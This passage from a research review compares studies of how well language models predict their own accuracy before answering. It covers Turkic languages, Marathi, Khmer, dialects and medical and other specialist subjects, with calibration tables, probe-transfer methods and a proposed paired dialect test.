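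The forecast overestimated accuracy in most of the weakest languages. The table averages the published accuracies and errors over the 11 models. The drops are approximate because the accuracies cover all questions, while the errors cover only some.

| Variety | Accuracy | Competence drop from English | Forecast drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 57% | 19 points | 22 points |
| Karakalpak | 37% | 39 points | 29 points |
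| Uzbek, Latin script | 36% | 40 points | 26 points |
| Uyghur, Latin script | 35% | 40 points | 29 points |
| Uyghur, Arabic script | 35% | 41 points | 33 points |
| Uzbek, Cyrillic script | 33% | 43 points | 25 points |

The forecast drops were large in all five of the weakest varieties, but 8 to 18 points too small. Each competence drop may also partly reflect harder questions, since the Turkic and English questions came from different exams. The forecast was too pessimistic by 9.8 points on average for the strongest model, Qwen3.5-35B. It was right 72% of the time about which of two languages a given model handles better.

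Two features of the test make the result look somewhat better than it would for a completely new language. When the researchers held out Kazakh in Latin script, they left the same questions in Cyrillic in the training data, and they did likewise for the other three languages with two scripts. They also counted English and Russian towards the 75%, although the anchor consists of the models' scores in those two languages. Some of the failures that the forecast missed were due to format. Gemma 2 9B scored 9.9% in Tatar, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the researchers could not extract an answer from most of its replies and counted those as wrong.

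### Predicting accuracy from facts about the language

A forecast can do without the model's confidence and even without questions in the new language. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, gave open models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages and predicted their accuracy from a few facts about the model and the language. In simplified form:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × log(model size) + c × log(web pages in the language) + d × grammatical distance from English

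The full version also includes whether reasoning is switched on and how these factors interact. After fitting it to 14 languages, the researchers could predict a particular model's accuracy in the 15th with an average error of 6.0 points. The error was 3.2 points when they predicted the average accuracy of all models in that language.

The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. It is therefore fairly easy to predict that most models will do worse in Marathi than in German, but much harder to predict which model will do unusually badly in Marathi. The formula predicted 75% accuracy for Apertus-70B in English, for example, but the model scored 23%. The collapse in Tamil that Du and colleagues found in models built on Qwen3.8 is the same kind of exception.

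A very small answer key makes the estimate more accurate. With results in the new language from ten templates (word problems whose names and numbers can vary), the estimation error for a particular model fell from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

A model's activations may contain some of the missing information. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly a model represents a sentence and its English translation. This requires translated sentences but no questions or answers, so it too can produce a forecast before the model answers anything. Across 44 languages, this similarity correlated with accuracy on a reading test at between 0.70 and 0.97 for six versions of three models. These figures are probably too high, because they use the best of 27 similarity measures, chosen separately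 for each model. A high correlation also doesn't show how many points a model will lose. Predicting that would require graded results in several languages to convert similarity into accuracy.

### Predicting scores from a description or from other scores

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked models to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. The models received a written description of each benchmark's task, data source and scoring method, but not its name or any results. GPT-5 predicted published scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0.

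Seven doctoral students who made 140 such predictions had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same items. GPT-5 did better than the students. Its error was lowest on multilingual benchmarks, at 12.0 points, though this is based on only 60 results. It was also better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder than at predicting exact scores. GPT-5 was predicting other models' scores, so these results show that it can judge what is hard for language models but don't test whether it can identify its own weaknesses.

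Scores on other benchmarks are more informative than a description. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They predicted the missing scores by adding together an overall level, adjustments for the model's strength and the benchmark's easiness, and a correction for models that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of task. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them this way, the median error was 4.6 points.

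Predictions for newly released models used only the scores of older models and a few scores for the new one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error.

GPT-5.5 did about as well when it saw how five similar models had scored on the same benchmark. Its median error was 4.7 points when the researchers hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 when they showed them. The names may have helped it recall published results.

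This method needs a few of the model's scores on other benchmarks, as well as other models' scores on the target benchmark. It could predict a new model's score on a Swahili exam that other models have already taken, but not its performance in a language in which nobody has graded any model.

| Forecast | What it needs for the new group | Timing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galyukshev and Alimova, without entropy | Text of some questions | Before answering | 8.1 points (mean) |
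| Galyukshev and Alimova, full version | Questions and short answers | Partly after | 7.7 points (mean) |
| Enevoldsen and colleagues | Facts about the language | Before answering | 6.0 points (mean) |
| Park and colleagues | Description of the test | Before answering | 14.7–14.8 points (mean) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Other models' scores on the test | Before answering | 4.6 points (median) |

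The median in the last row isn't comparable with the means above it, because a few very large misses raise a mean but hardly affect a median. The means are also hard to compare with each other, because scores on hundreds of unrelated benchmarks vary more, and so are harder to predict, than one model's scores on the same mathematics problems in different languages. The improvements over a simple average are much more alike: 31% for the full Turkic forecast, 39% for the mathematics problems, and 31% to 36% for GPT-5's predictions from descriptions.

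## Forecasts by language and dialect

A person who wants to use a chatbot in Yoruba can ask it which languages it supports. The reply is a crude forecast of how well the chatbot will do in each language. It gives no percentages, but people will expect good answers in any language on the list. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared such lists with what five models could do in 203 languages.

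### Twenty requests for the same list

Each model received 20 English paraphrases of a request to list the languages it supports. After each list, the model wrote a sentence in every language it had named. GlotLID, a language-identification tool, then checked whether each sentence was in the right language.

| Model | Named at least once | Named all 20 times | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times |
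|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 |

Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from one language to 183, and only English appeared on all of them. Checking shortened every model's list, with GPT-5.4's falling from 187 languages to 134. GlotLID may account for part of this drop, because it returned the expected code for only 81% of 2,010 sentences in known languages. It can't explain the variation between requests, which existed before any checking.

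Naming more languages didn't mean better performance. When asked to write at length in the 14 languages with the least text available, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept to the requested language 89% of the time, the best result of the five models, though it had named only 18 languages. GPT-5.4 had named 187 and kept to the requested language 74% of the time.

Replies about single languages were unreliable too. Claude Opus 4.6 replied "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, but it translated an Acehnese sentence into English. Llama 4 Maverick did the same with Welsh. Translating out of a language is easier than writing in it, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. GPT-5.4 denied being able to use Tagalog, but the question contained the database code "Q34057" instead of the language's name, so that reply is not evidence.

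The models also rarely declined tasks they would do badly. They could reply that they were unable to perform a task, but they typically attempted more than 94% of requests for stories, practice conversations, translation and programming, and often more than 98%. Between 59% (Qwen 3.5) and 86% (Claude Opus 4.6) of their programs passed the tests. GPT-5.4 scored highest on translation out of English, with 35 out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. Machine translation of the requests may have caused some failures, but in the languages with the least text, the quality of a translated request correlated only weakly with success.

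### Percentages in English and Marathi

The most direct test of forecasts across languages is in *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles, and estimated their chance of solving each one. They then answered in response to a separate prompt. Kale repeated the experiment with everything, including the request for a forecast, translated into Marathi, a language of western India.

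Three native speakers also wrote 201 new questions in Marathi about local events. One question was in which part of the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022. The events happened before the models' training data ended, but much of the information about them was available mainly in Marathi.

The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of the forecasts.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
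|---|---|---|
| Trivia, English → Marathi | 0.195 → 0.205 | 0.071 → 0.122 |
| Mathematics, English → Marathi | 0.381 → 0.411 | 0.188 → 0.192 |
| Logic, English → Marathi | 0.483 → 0.511 | 0.341 → 0.332 |
| Local questions, Marathi only | 0.421 | 0.378 |

Translation barely changed the models' expected calibration error (ECE), except for Claude's on trivia. Kale concludes that the models' self-assessment carries over well to another language. But the paper doesn't give accuracy or average forecasts for each language, so we can't tell how much either fell.

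ECE still gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in accuracy the forecasts missed. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average overconfidence, so the rise in ECE is the part of the drop that its forecasts missed. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's forecasts missed about 1 point of the drop on translated trivia, and Claude's missed about 5. How impressive that is depends on whether accuracy fell by, say, 20 points or only 2.

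The forecasts were much worse on the local questions. By the same calculation, moving from English trivia to local questions in Marathi increased overconfidence by about 23 points for GPT-5.4 and 31 for Claude. The forecasts were barely better than chance at separating questions the models answered correctly from those they got wrong, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56. Confidence stated after answering was better at this but still weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.62.

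Kale cautions that the local questions also differ from the translated ones in covering recent news and in being graded by hand. The study has no English version of the local questions either. If the forecasts were just as inflated in English, the cause would be missing knowledge rather than the language.

Missing knowledge is a plausible cause. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from across the experiment, those containing invented facts had an average forecast of 84%, the highest of the three types of error. Tests built by translating English trivia may make forecasts look better than they would be in use, because a Marathi speaker is more likely than an English speaker to ask about Nashik.

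Kale told the models not to solve the problems while forecasting, but left most settings at their defaults and doesn't report whether these allowed hidden reasoning, so the models may have worked on the problems anyway. The study also covers only one language besides English, Marathi, which has far more speakers and written text than most of the world's languages, so the results may not apply to less common ones.

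### Whether confidence falls as far as accuracy

Most multilingual research measures confidence after the model has chosen an answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the probability of the chosen option. It tested eight families of open models on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions, which together cover more than 100 languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between confidence and accuracy (expected calibration error, or ECE) averaged 23.1% in languages other than English and was 4.6% in English.

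Seven of the eight model families had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) outside English, and all eight had a lower AUROC. LLaMA3's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Training on more languages may help. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher outside English than in English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the difference was 1.6 points.

The ECE figures may be unreliable. Mistral answered only 0.1% of the Bengali questions correctly, so by the usual formula its reported ECE of 49.7% should almost equal its average confidence. An average confidence that high would give a Brier score of at least 0.247, but the reported score is 0.117. The calculation may have given bins with few questions as much weight as bins with many. Mistral's accuracy is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format.

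Average accuracy and average confidence avoid the problem with bins. Here they are for LLaMA3 on exam questions:

| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Competence drop | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | | |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | 9.9 points | 17.3 points |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 18.2 points | 34.8 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 29.0 points | 27.3 points |
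| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 33.8 points | 29.4 points |
| Average of 14 languages | 41.2% | 34.5% | 20.0 points | 24.3 points |

LLaMA3's confidence fell in every language, and on average it fell more than its accuracy did. In Yoruba and Swahili, the fall in confidence reflected most of the drop in accuracy. But LLaMA3 was less confident in Japanese than in Yoruba, even though it was nearly 16 points more accurate in Japanese. Its average confidence would be a poor guide to which of the two languages it handles better.

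Aya, a model of similar size designed for many languages, makes the opposite error. Its accuracy fell from 57.4% in English to an average of 45.5% in other languages. Its confidence scores were too high in both cases and similarly distributed, so they reflected little of the drop. If a hospital took a confidence cut-off that works well in English and applied it to other languages, it would reject many correct answers from LLaMA3 and accept too many wrong ones from Aya.

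The two errors also need different corrections. Temperature scaling, a standard method, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. Using one factor for all languages reduced Aya's ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%, because Aya was overconfident in every language. It increased LLaMA3's ECE from 22.4% to 23.4%, because a factor that raises the model's low confidence in Japanese also worsens its good calibration in English.

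An earlier comparison, *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller effect on discrimination. It measured post-answer confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, using three methods on four sets of questions. GPT-3.5's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well in all five languages (average AUROC 0.68 to 0.71), but its confidence percentages were much less accurate in Thai (average ECE 41%) than in English (23%).

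Xue and colleagues also used GPT-4 to generate questions about the culture, history and geography of particular countries. The models answered most accurately, and their confidence was most informative, when the question was in that country's language. Translating a local question into English may therefore make both the answer and the confidence estimate worse.

### When confidence follows accuracy more closely

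Du and colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each option. On average, the models' confidence fell about half as much as their accuracy, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili, such as whether a text is toxic, and by 8.4 points on knowledge questions in Tamil.

The source of the translation mattered as well:

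| Translation | Competence drop | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
| By machine, from the makers of the test | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| By a language model, for this study | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

Accuracy hardly dropped in the last row, so the apparent near-perfect match between confidence and accuracy there is weak evidence that confidence follows a drop. The rows cover different tasks and languages, so they aren't strictly comparable. However, a controlled comparison on two of the tests supports the pattern, because the models scored higher on a language model's translation than on a person's in all 23 combinations of test and language. Researchers who translate a test with a language model could conclude that confidence is reliable in Swahili when the translation has only made the questions unusually easy.

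*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) reports an exception, again using confidence measured after answering. Jev, another decision model, classified the sentiment of texts in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia. It was less overconfident in the regional languages, by 4.0 points on one dataset and 2.3 on another, because its confidence fell slightly more than its accuracy did. Its average confidence was a good guide to its accuracy in these languages, but its confidence in individual answers separated right from wrong less well than in Indonesian.

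A model can report lower confidence in a language where it scores higher. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, had open models rate how easy texts were to read and then state their confidence from 1 to 9. In one comparison, the ratings identified the easier of two articles in 94.7% of French pairs and 88.7% of English pairs, yet confidence was lower in French. The model may have been less confident in French regardless of how well it performed. However, each language had only 150 pairs, so the difference in accuracy is nine pairs and could be due to chance.

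Corrections to a model's confidence usually have to be fitted to each language. Du and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 500 graded items per language, which cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English correction in other languages made the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

### Confidence from earlier layers

Part of the problem may lie in the last steps of the computation. Zhou and colleagues calculated probabilities from every layer, as Chen and colleagues did for Internal Confidence, and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the answer that the model finally chose:

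confidence at layer ℓ = probability of the final answer, calculated from the activations at layer ℓ

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved up to the final layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share. The last layers turn this into words, and mostly English training may have made their probabilities well calibrated mainly for English. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

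For each language, their best method uses graded questions to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final one, then averages those layers' probabilities. It also fits a correction for each language, but the table shows the results without it.

| Model | ECE, final layer | ECE, chosen layers | AUROC, final layer | AUROC, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8B) | 22.4% | 6.0% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
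| Aya (8B) | 24.4% | 11.4% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.5% | 6.1% | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The improved AUROCs of the two Llama models show that their earlier layers contained information about correctness that the final layer had partly lost. For Aya, the method improved only the percentages. Choosing the layers required about 1,000 graded questions per language, and that many could be hard to find in Yoruba.

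Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing a layer for each question without knowing its language. On mathematics problems that LLaMA3 solved step by step, this lowered the average ECE outside English from 38.4% to 19.2%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 20.1%. All these methods need the model's answer, because they trace the probability of that answer back through the layers.

### Moving a probe between languages

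Graded answers are scarce in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. If languages share a representation in a model's middle layers, a question-only probe trained in English might also work in Khmer.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested this with questions that have a false premise ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") and questions that don't ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). They translated the questions from English into seven Asian languages and trained a probe in each language to tell the two kinds apart. At the layer where probes transferred best in Qwen2.5 7B, the English probe classified 89% of English questions correctly but only 79% of Khmer ones.

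They then adjusted the activations so that a probe from one language would fit another. The simpler adjustment is a mean shift:

shift = average English activations − average Khmer activations

adjusted question = Khmer question's activations + shift

Suppose a model had two activations per question, averaging (2, 3) in English and (5, 1) in Khmer. The shift from Khmer to English is (−3, 2), so a Khmer question at (6, 0) moves to (3, 2). The English probe then scores it as if it were an English question.

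A mean shift moves every question by the same amount. A linear projection can also rotate and stretch the activations. It uses a matrix W, chosen to bring translated questions as close as possible to their English versions:

W = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖English activations − Khmer activations × W‖²

The sum runs over pairs of translated questions. Researchers fit W on one set of pairs and apply it to new Khmer questions.

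The mean shift closed much of the gap between a probe's accuracy in the language it was trained on and in other languages, and the projection closed nearly all of it. In a larger version of Qwen2.5, the best result in Khmer was 88.2%, from a probe trained on Malay and applied to projected Khmer questions. Neither adjustment needs graded answers in Khmer. The projection needs translated questions, but unrelated texts in the two languages are enough to approximate the mean shift.

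The probe's label describes the question, not the model's performance, so the probe doesn't yet forecast success. A premise that is false in English is also false in Khmer, and a probe can still detect it in Khmer even if the model answers much worse in that language. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B correctly handled 30.6% of the false-premise questions in English but only 8.2% in Khmer.

The same group tested questions about people and things that don't exist, which are unanswerable in every language. Detecting these questions would help a system avoid some invented answers, but it wouldn't identify a question such as "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" that the model can answer in English but not in Yoruba.

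Although a mean shift might help a probe trained to predict success rank Khmer questions, it would also prevent the probe from forecasting lower average accuracy in Khmer than in English. The average score of a linear probe depends only on the average activations, which the shift makes the same in both languages. The average scores would therefore be equal, however inaccurate the model was in Khmer. A projection has a similar effect because it moves each Khmer question towards its English version, and so moves its score towards the English one.

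### A French probe in five other languages

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes to predict whether answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (with reasoning turned off) were correct. They used French questions for training, then applied the probes unchanged to five other languages. One version read the last token of the question, so it made its forecast before the model answered. Another read the last token of the answer.

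The table shows the pre-answer version for Qwen3 8B on short factual questions. For comparison, the fourth column gives the AUROC of a probe trained in the test language.

| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
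| Polish | 16% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The French probe worked about as well as each language's own probe in Spanish, English and Russian, and somewhat less well in Polish. In Japanese, it lost most of its ability to predict whether the model would succeed. The Japanese probe had an AUROC of 0.78, which shows that the information was present, but in a form the French probe couldn't detect. On a second, exam-based set of questions, the French probe did better in Japanese, with an AUROC of 0.64.

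Probes that read the end of the answer generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. On the factual questions, letting the French probe read the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.82 in Spanish and from 0.72 to 0.80 in Russian. However, the pre-answer version usually had lower calibration error (ECE) in the new languages.

These results provide little evidence about whether the probe predicts the drop in competence. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate, as one would expect if the probe kept predicting the French success rate in other languages instead of adjusting to them. On the exam questions, for example, the model's accuracy was 27% in French and 40% in English, and the probe's ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.26. The paper doesn't report average forecasts, so it is unclear how much of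 the change in accuracy the probe predicted.

A low ECE is also easy to achieve on these questions. One baseline predicted success at random, at the model's success rate in training. Its ECE on the factual questions averaged 0.04 across the languages, lower than the probe's ECE in any single language.

All six languages have plenty of written text, and both models have only 8 billion parameters. Kyriakou and colleagues expect probes to transfer less well to languages that are less related to the source, use another script or have less training text. Yoruba is unrelated to French and has little text available, so the results for Spanish are a poor guide to how well probes would transfer to Yoruba.

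### Dialects

The standard and dialect versions of a question may differ by a single word. In Scottish English, for example, "the car needs washed" means "the car needs washing". A model could lower its forecast for the dialect version because it recognises the dialect as one in which it does badly, or because it has more trouble processing the question.

The first way depends on identifying the dialect, and models often fail to identify even the language. Mukherjee and colleagues showed the five models sentences in languages that each model had already written recognisably, and the models gave the right language code for 56% to 74% of the sentences. The test may understate their ability, because it used a standard that has no codes for many smaller languages. It also didn't cover dialects of English, which are presumably harder to tell apart because they share most of their words.

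Understanding a language variety and writing it are separate abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese, which is spoken in Portugal and resembles Portuguese and Spanish. A model that is good at those two languages might follow an instruction in Mirandese but write Mirandese badly. A single forecast for Mirandese would then be wrong for one of the two tasks.

Small changes in the form of a language can affect accuracy. In Galyukshev and Alimova's tests, models did slightly worse on Uzbek in Cyrillic script than in Latin. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) notes that annotation models, which label texts by category, routinely perform worst on dialects and non-Western text. In its own test of 266 Indian English items, Jev correctly labelled 106 that the best language model got wrong, so that model was right on at most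 160, or 60%. The test has no matching items in standard English, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the dialect.

The researchers expected Jev's confidence to be less reliable on Indian English than on other text, but it was more reliable. Jev's ECE was 0.063 on the Indian English task, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. None of the other 21 models had an ECE below 0.181 on Indian English, so the good result is specific to Jev. It also comes from one small test of one dialect, and the other seven tasks differ from it in more than dialect. The confidence was measured after Jev answered, and the task was to label text in Indian English rather than answer questions asked in it.

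### A paired test for dialects

No published experiment appears to have compared pre-answer forecasts between a dialect and the standard form of the same language. A paired test could fill this gap:

1. Speakers of the dialect rewrite standard questions in the way they would naturally ask them. Other speakers check that each pair has the same meaning and the same correct answer.
2. The researchers write a third version of each question in the standard language, with equally unusual but correct wording.
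3. The model forecasts its chance of answering each version correctly, with reasoning turned off and in separate conversations.
4. In further separate conversations, it answers each version several times.
5. The researchers compare the competence drop with the forecast drop and check whether the forecast falls most on the questions where accuracy falls most.

People should do the rewriting, because Du and colleagues' results for translation suggest that a language model's version may stay too close to the standard wording. The third version shows what lowers the forecast. If the forecast falls as much for unusual standard wording as for the dialect, but accuracy falls only for the dialect, the cause is odd phrasing rather than the model's weakness in the dialect.

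A calibration test needs both a dialect version and a standard English version, because the dialect version alone would not show how much of the model's overconfidence was already there in standard English.

The test would need many questions, because dialect losses may be small. Suppose the model answers each version once, and the dialect changes 16% of its answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. With 200 pairs of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point drop extends about 7 points either way, so it nearly includes zero. With 1,000 pairs, it extends about 3 points either way. Several attempts at each question would narrow it further.

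Researchers with access to a model's activations could run a success probe on the same pairs. They should not apply a mean shift between the two versions, because it would remove the average difference they are trying to measure. They could also repeat the forecasts, naming the dialect before each question. If the forecasts become more accurate only then, the model has some information about its weakness in the dialect but does not identify the dialect from the question.

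## Forecasts by specialist domain

The field of a specialist question is usually clear from its vocabulary, whereas a dialect can be hard to identify. A model can presumably recognize from "estoppel" that a question is about law, or from "glomerulus" that it is about kidneys. To forecast a drop in competence, it also needs some indication that it does worse in that field. Most research on specialist fields measures confidence given with or after an answer rather than before it.

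### Training on some topics and forecasting on others

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction after reading the question and its options, but before reasoning or answering. The researchers tested them only on topics that were not in the training set.

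Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, forecasts from a probe had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from the switch to a probe.

The researchers then checked what the trained forecasts were tracking. One candidate was accuracy, defined as the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not it is correct:

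consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ highest possible entropy)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

On new topics in science and medicine, most models' forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. In arithmetic, where the new topics were similar to those in training, the forecasts followed accuracy. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

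| New topics in | Forecast and accuracy | Forecast and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

A forecast like this will fall in an unfamiliar medical subspecialty if the model doesn't clearly favor one option, but it will stay high if the model consistently picks the same wrong one. On the medical questions, Qwen's forecasts never went below 25%, the score expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Similarly, models' choices in Ackerman's Delegate Game tracked their uncertainty between options more closely than their errors.

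Yax and colleagues deliberately chose training and test topics on which the models were about equally accurate, so there was little drop in accuracy to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far forecasts fall when a model moves to a weaker field.

*MedCoG* (2026) describes a medical system that uses a simpler form of self-assessment. A model rates each case's complexity, familiarity and need for specialist knowledge, and the system uses these ratings to choose a reasoning strategy. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash requested medical facts too often, while o3-mini rated cases as more typical than they were. The ratings don't measure the chance of success, but a model that rates unusual cases as typical would probably also overestimate that chance.

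### Which subjects have the most informative confidence

The broadest comparison of subjects measures models' confidence after they answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models 1,500 questions from the MMLU exam collection, 250 from each of six subject groups. In each reply, the model chose an option and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Subject group | Average AUROC |
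|---|---|
| Applied and professional, such as law, medicine and accounting | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Only the top and bottom of this order are stable. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group always came first, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The applied group's lead was statistically significant over every group except factual recall, and none of the differences among the other five groups was significant.

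The order of subjects for any single model is much less reliable. Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, and the subject scores from the two halves had a typical correlation of only 0.16. Strong models make few mistakes, so their subject scores are based on few wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, but it got only seven of the science questions wrong.

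The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, because of an error in processing its replies. The software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence figure, which happened in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800. Leaving the model out doesn't change the order of the subjects.

The applied group had the best discrimination but the lowest accuracy, at 82.8%, compared with 92.2% in the humanities. A model can therefore be less accurate in a field but better at identifying its wrong answers there. Cacioli's suggested explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that applied questions often depend on recalling a specific fact, while a formal problem can lead through plausible steps to a wrong answer. Cacioli reports discrimination by subject but not average confidence,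 so the results don't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Other researchers could calculate this, because Cacioli has released every answer and confidence figure.

Newer models had higher AUROCs for two reasons. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with high confidence, but on the rest it was nearly as confident as Gemma 3 had been. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of the questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently got wrong, but its average confidence on the rest was 81, compared with 89 for Opus 4.1. Lower confidence in wrong answers is the more useful improvement in a field where a model remains weak.

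### Why science also came last in a second study

An earlier study, Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (March 2026), also found that confidence was least informative in science. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the finished answer, so this evidence, too, comes from after the model has answered.

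The study uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. In this study, the two things are the model's right and wrong answers. To compare subjects, Cacioli calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

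score = information that confidence gives about correctness ÷ total uncertainty about correctness

The score runs from 0, when confidence is useless for finding mistakes, to 1, when it identifies all of them. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. If 80% of the more confident half and 20% of the less confident half are right, the score is 0.28. If those figures are 72% and 28%, it falls to 0.14.

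| Model | Science and technology | Popular culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.140 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.256 | 0.331 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.148 | 0.303 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.079 | 0.275 |

After a scoring correction, science and technology had the lowest score of the six subjects in all four models. The original scoring software often rejected correct answers in longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and removed most of the evidence for an earlier claim that more accurate models had less informative confidence. It strengthened the science result, because Gemma's lowest score had previously been in geography. About 18% of the answers that the new software rejects are still correct, so small differences between subjects may not be reliable.

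### Invented organs and missing answers

In medicine, researchers have tested whether models notice that a question has no valid answer. MetaMedQA (Griot et al., 2025) adds the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to medical exam questions. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions, including some that are ambiguous or malformed and others about the Glianorex, a fictional organ.

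*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, the best model in an earlier study, recognised the limits of its knowledge only 3.7% of the time. Hills disputes that this shows a lack of ability. When asked who was most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", GPT-4o chose one of the patients described. When Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. More than ten repetitions gave similar results. But the model raised this doubt only after a question that invited it, and Hills didn't measure how often the same question makes a model doubt a correct answer.

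A later reanalysis, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), compared a small older model with a much stronger one on all 1,373 questions.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

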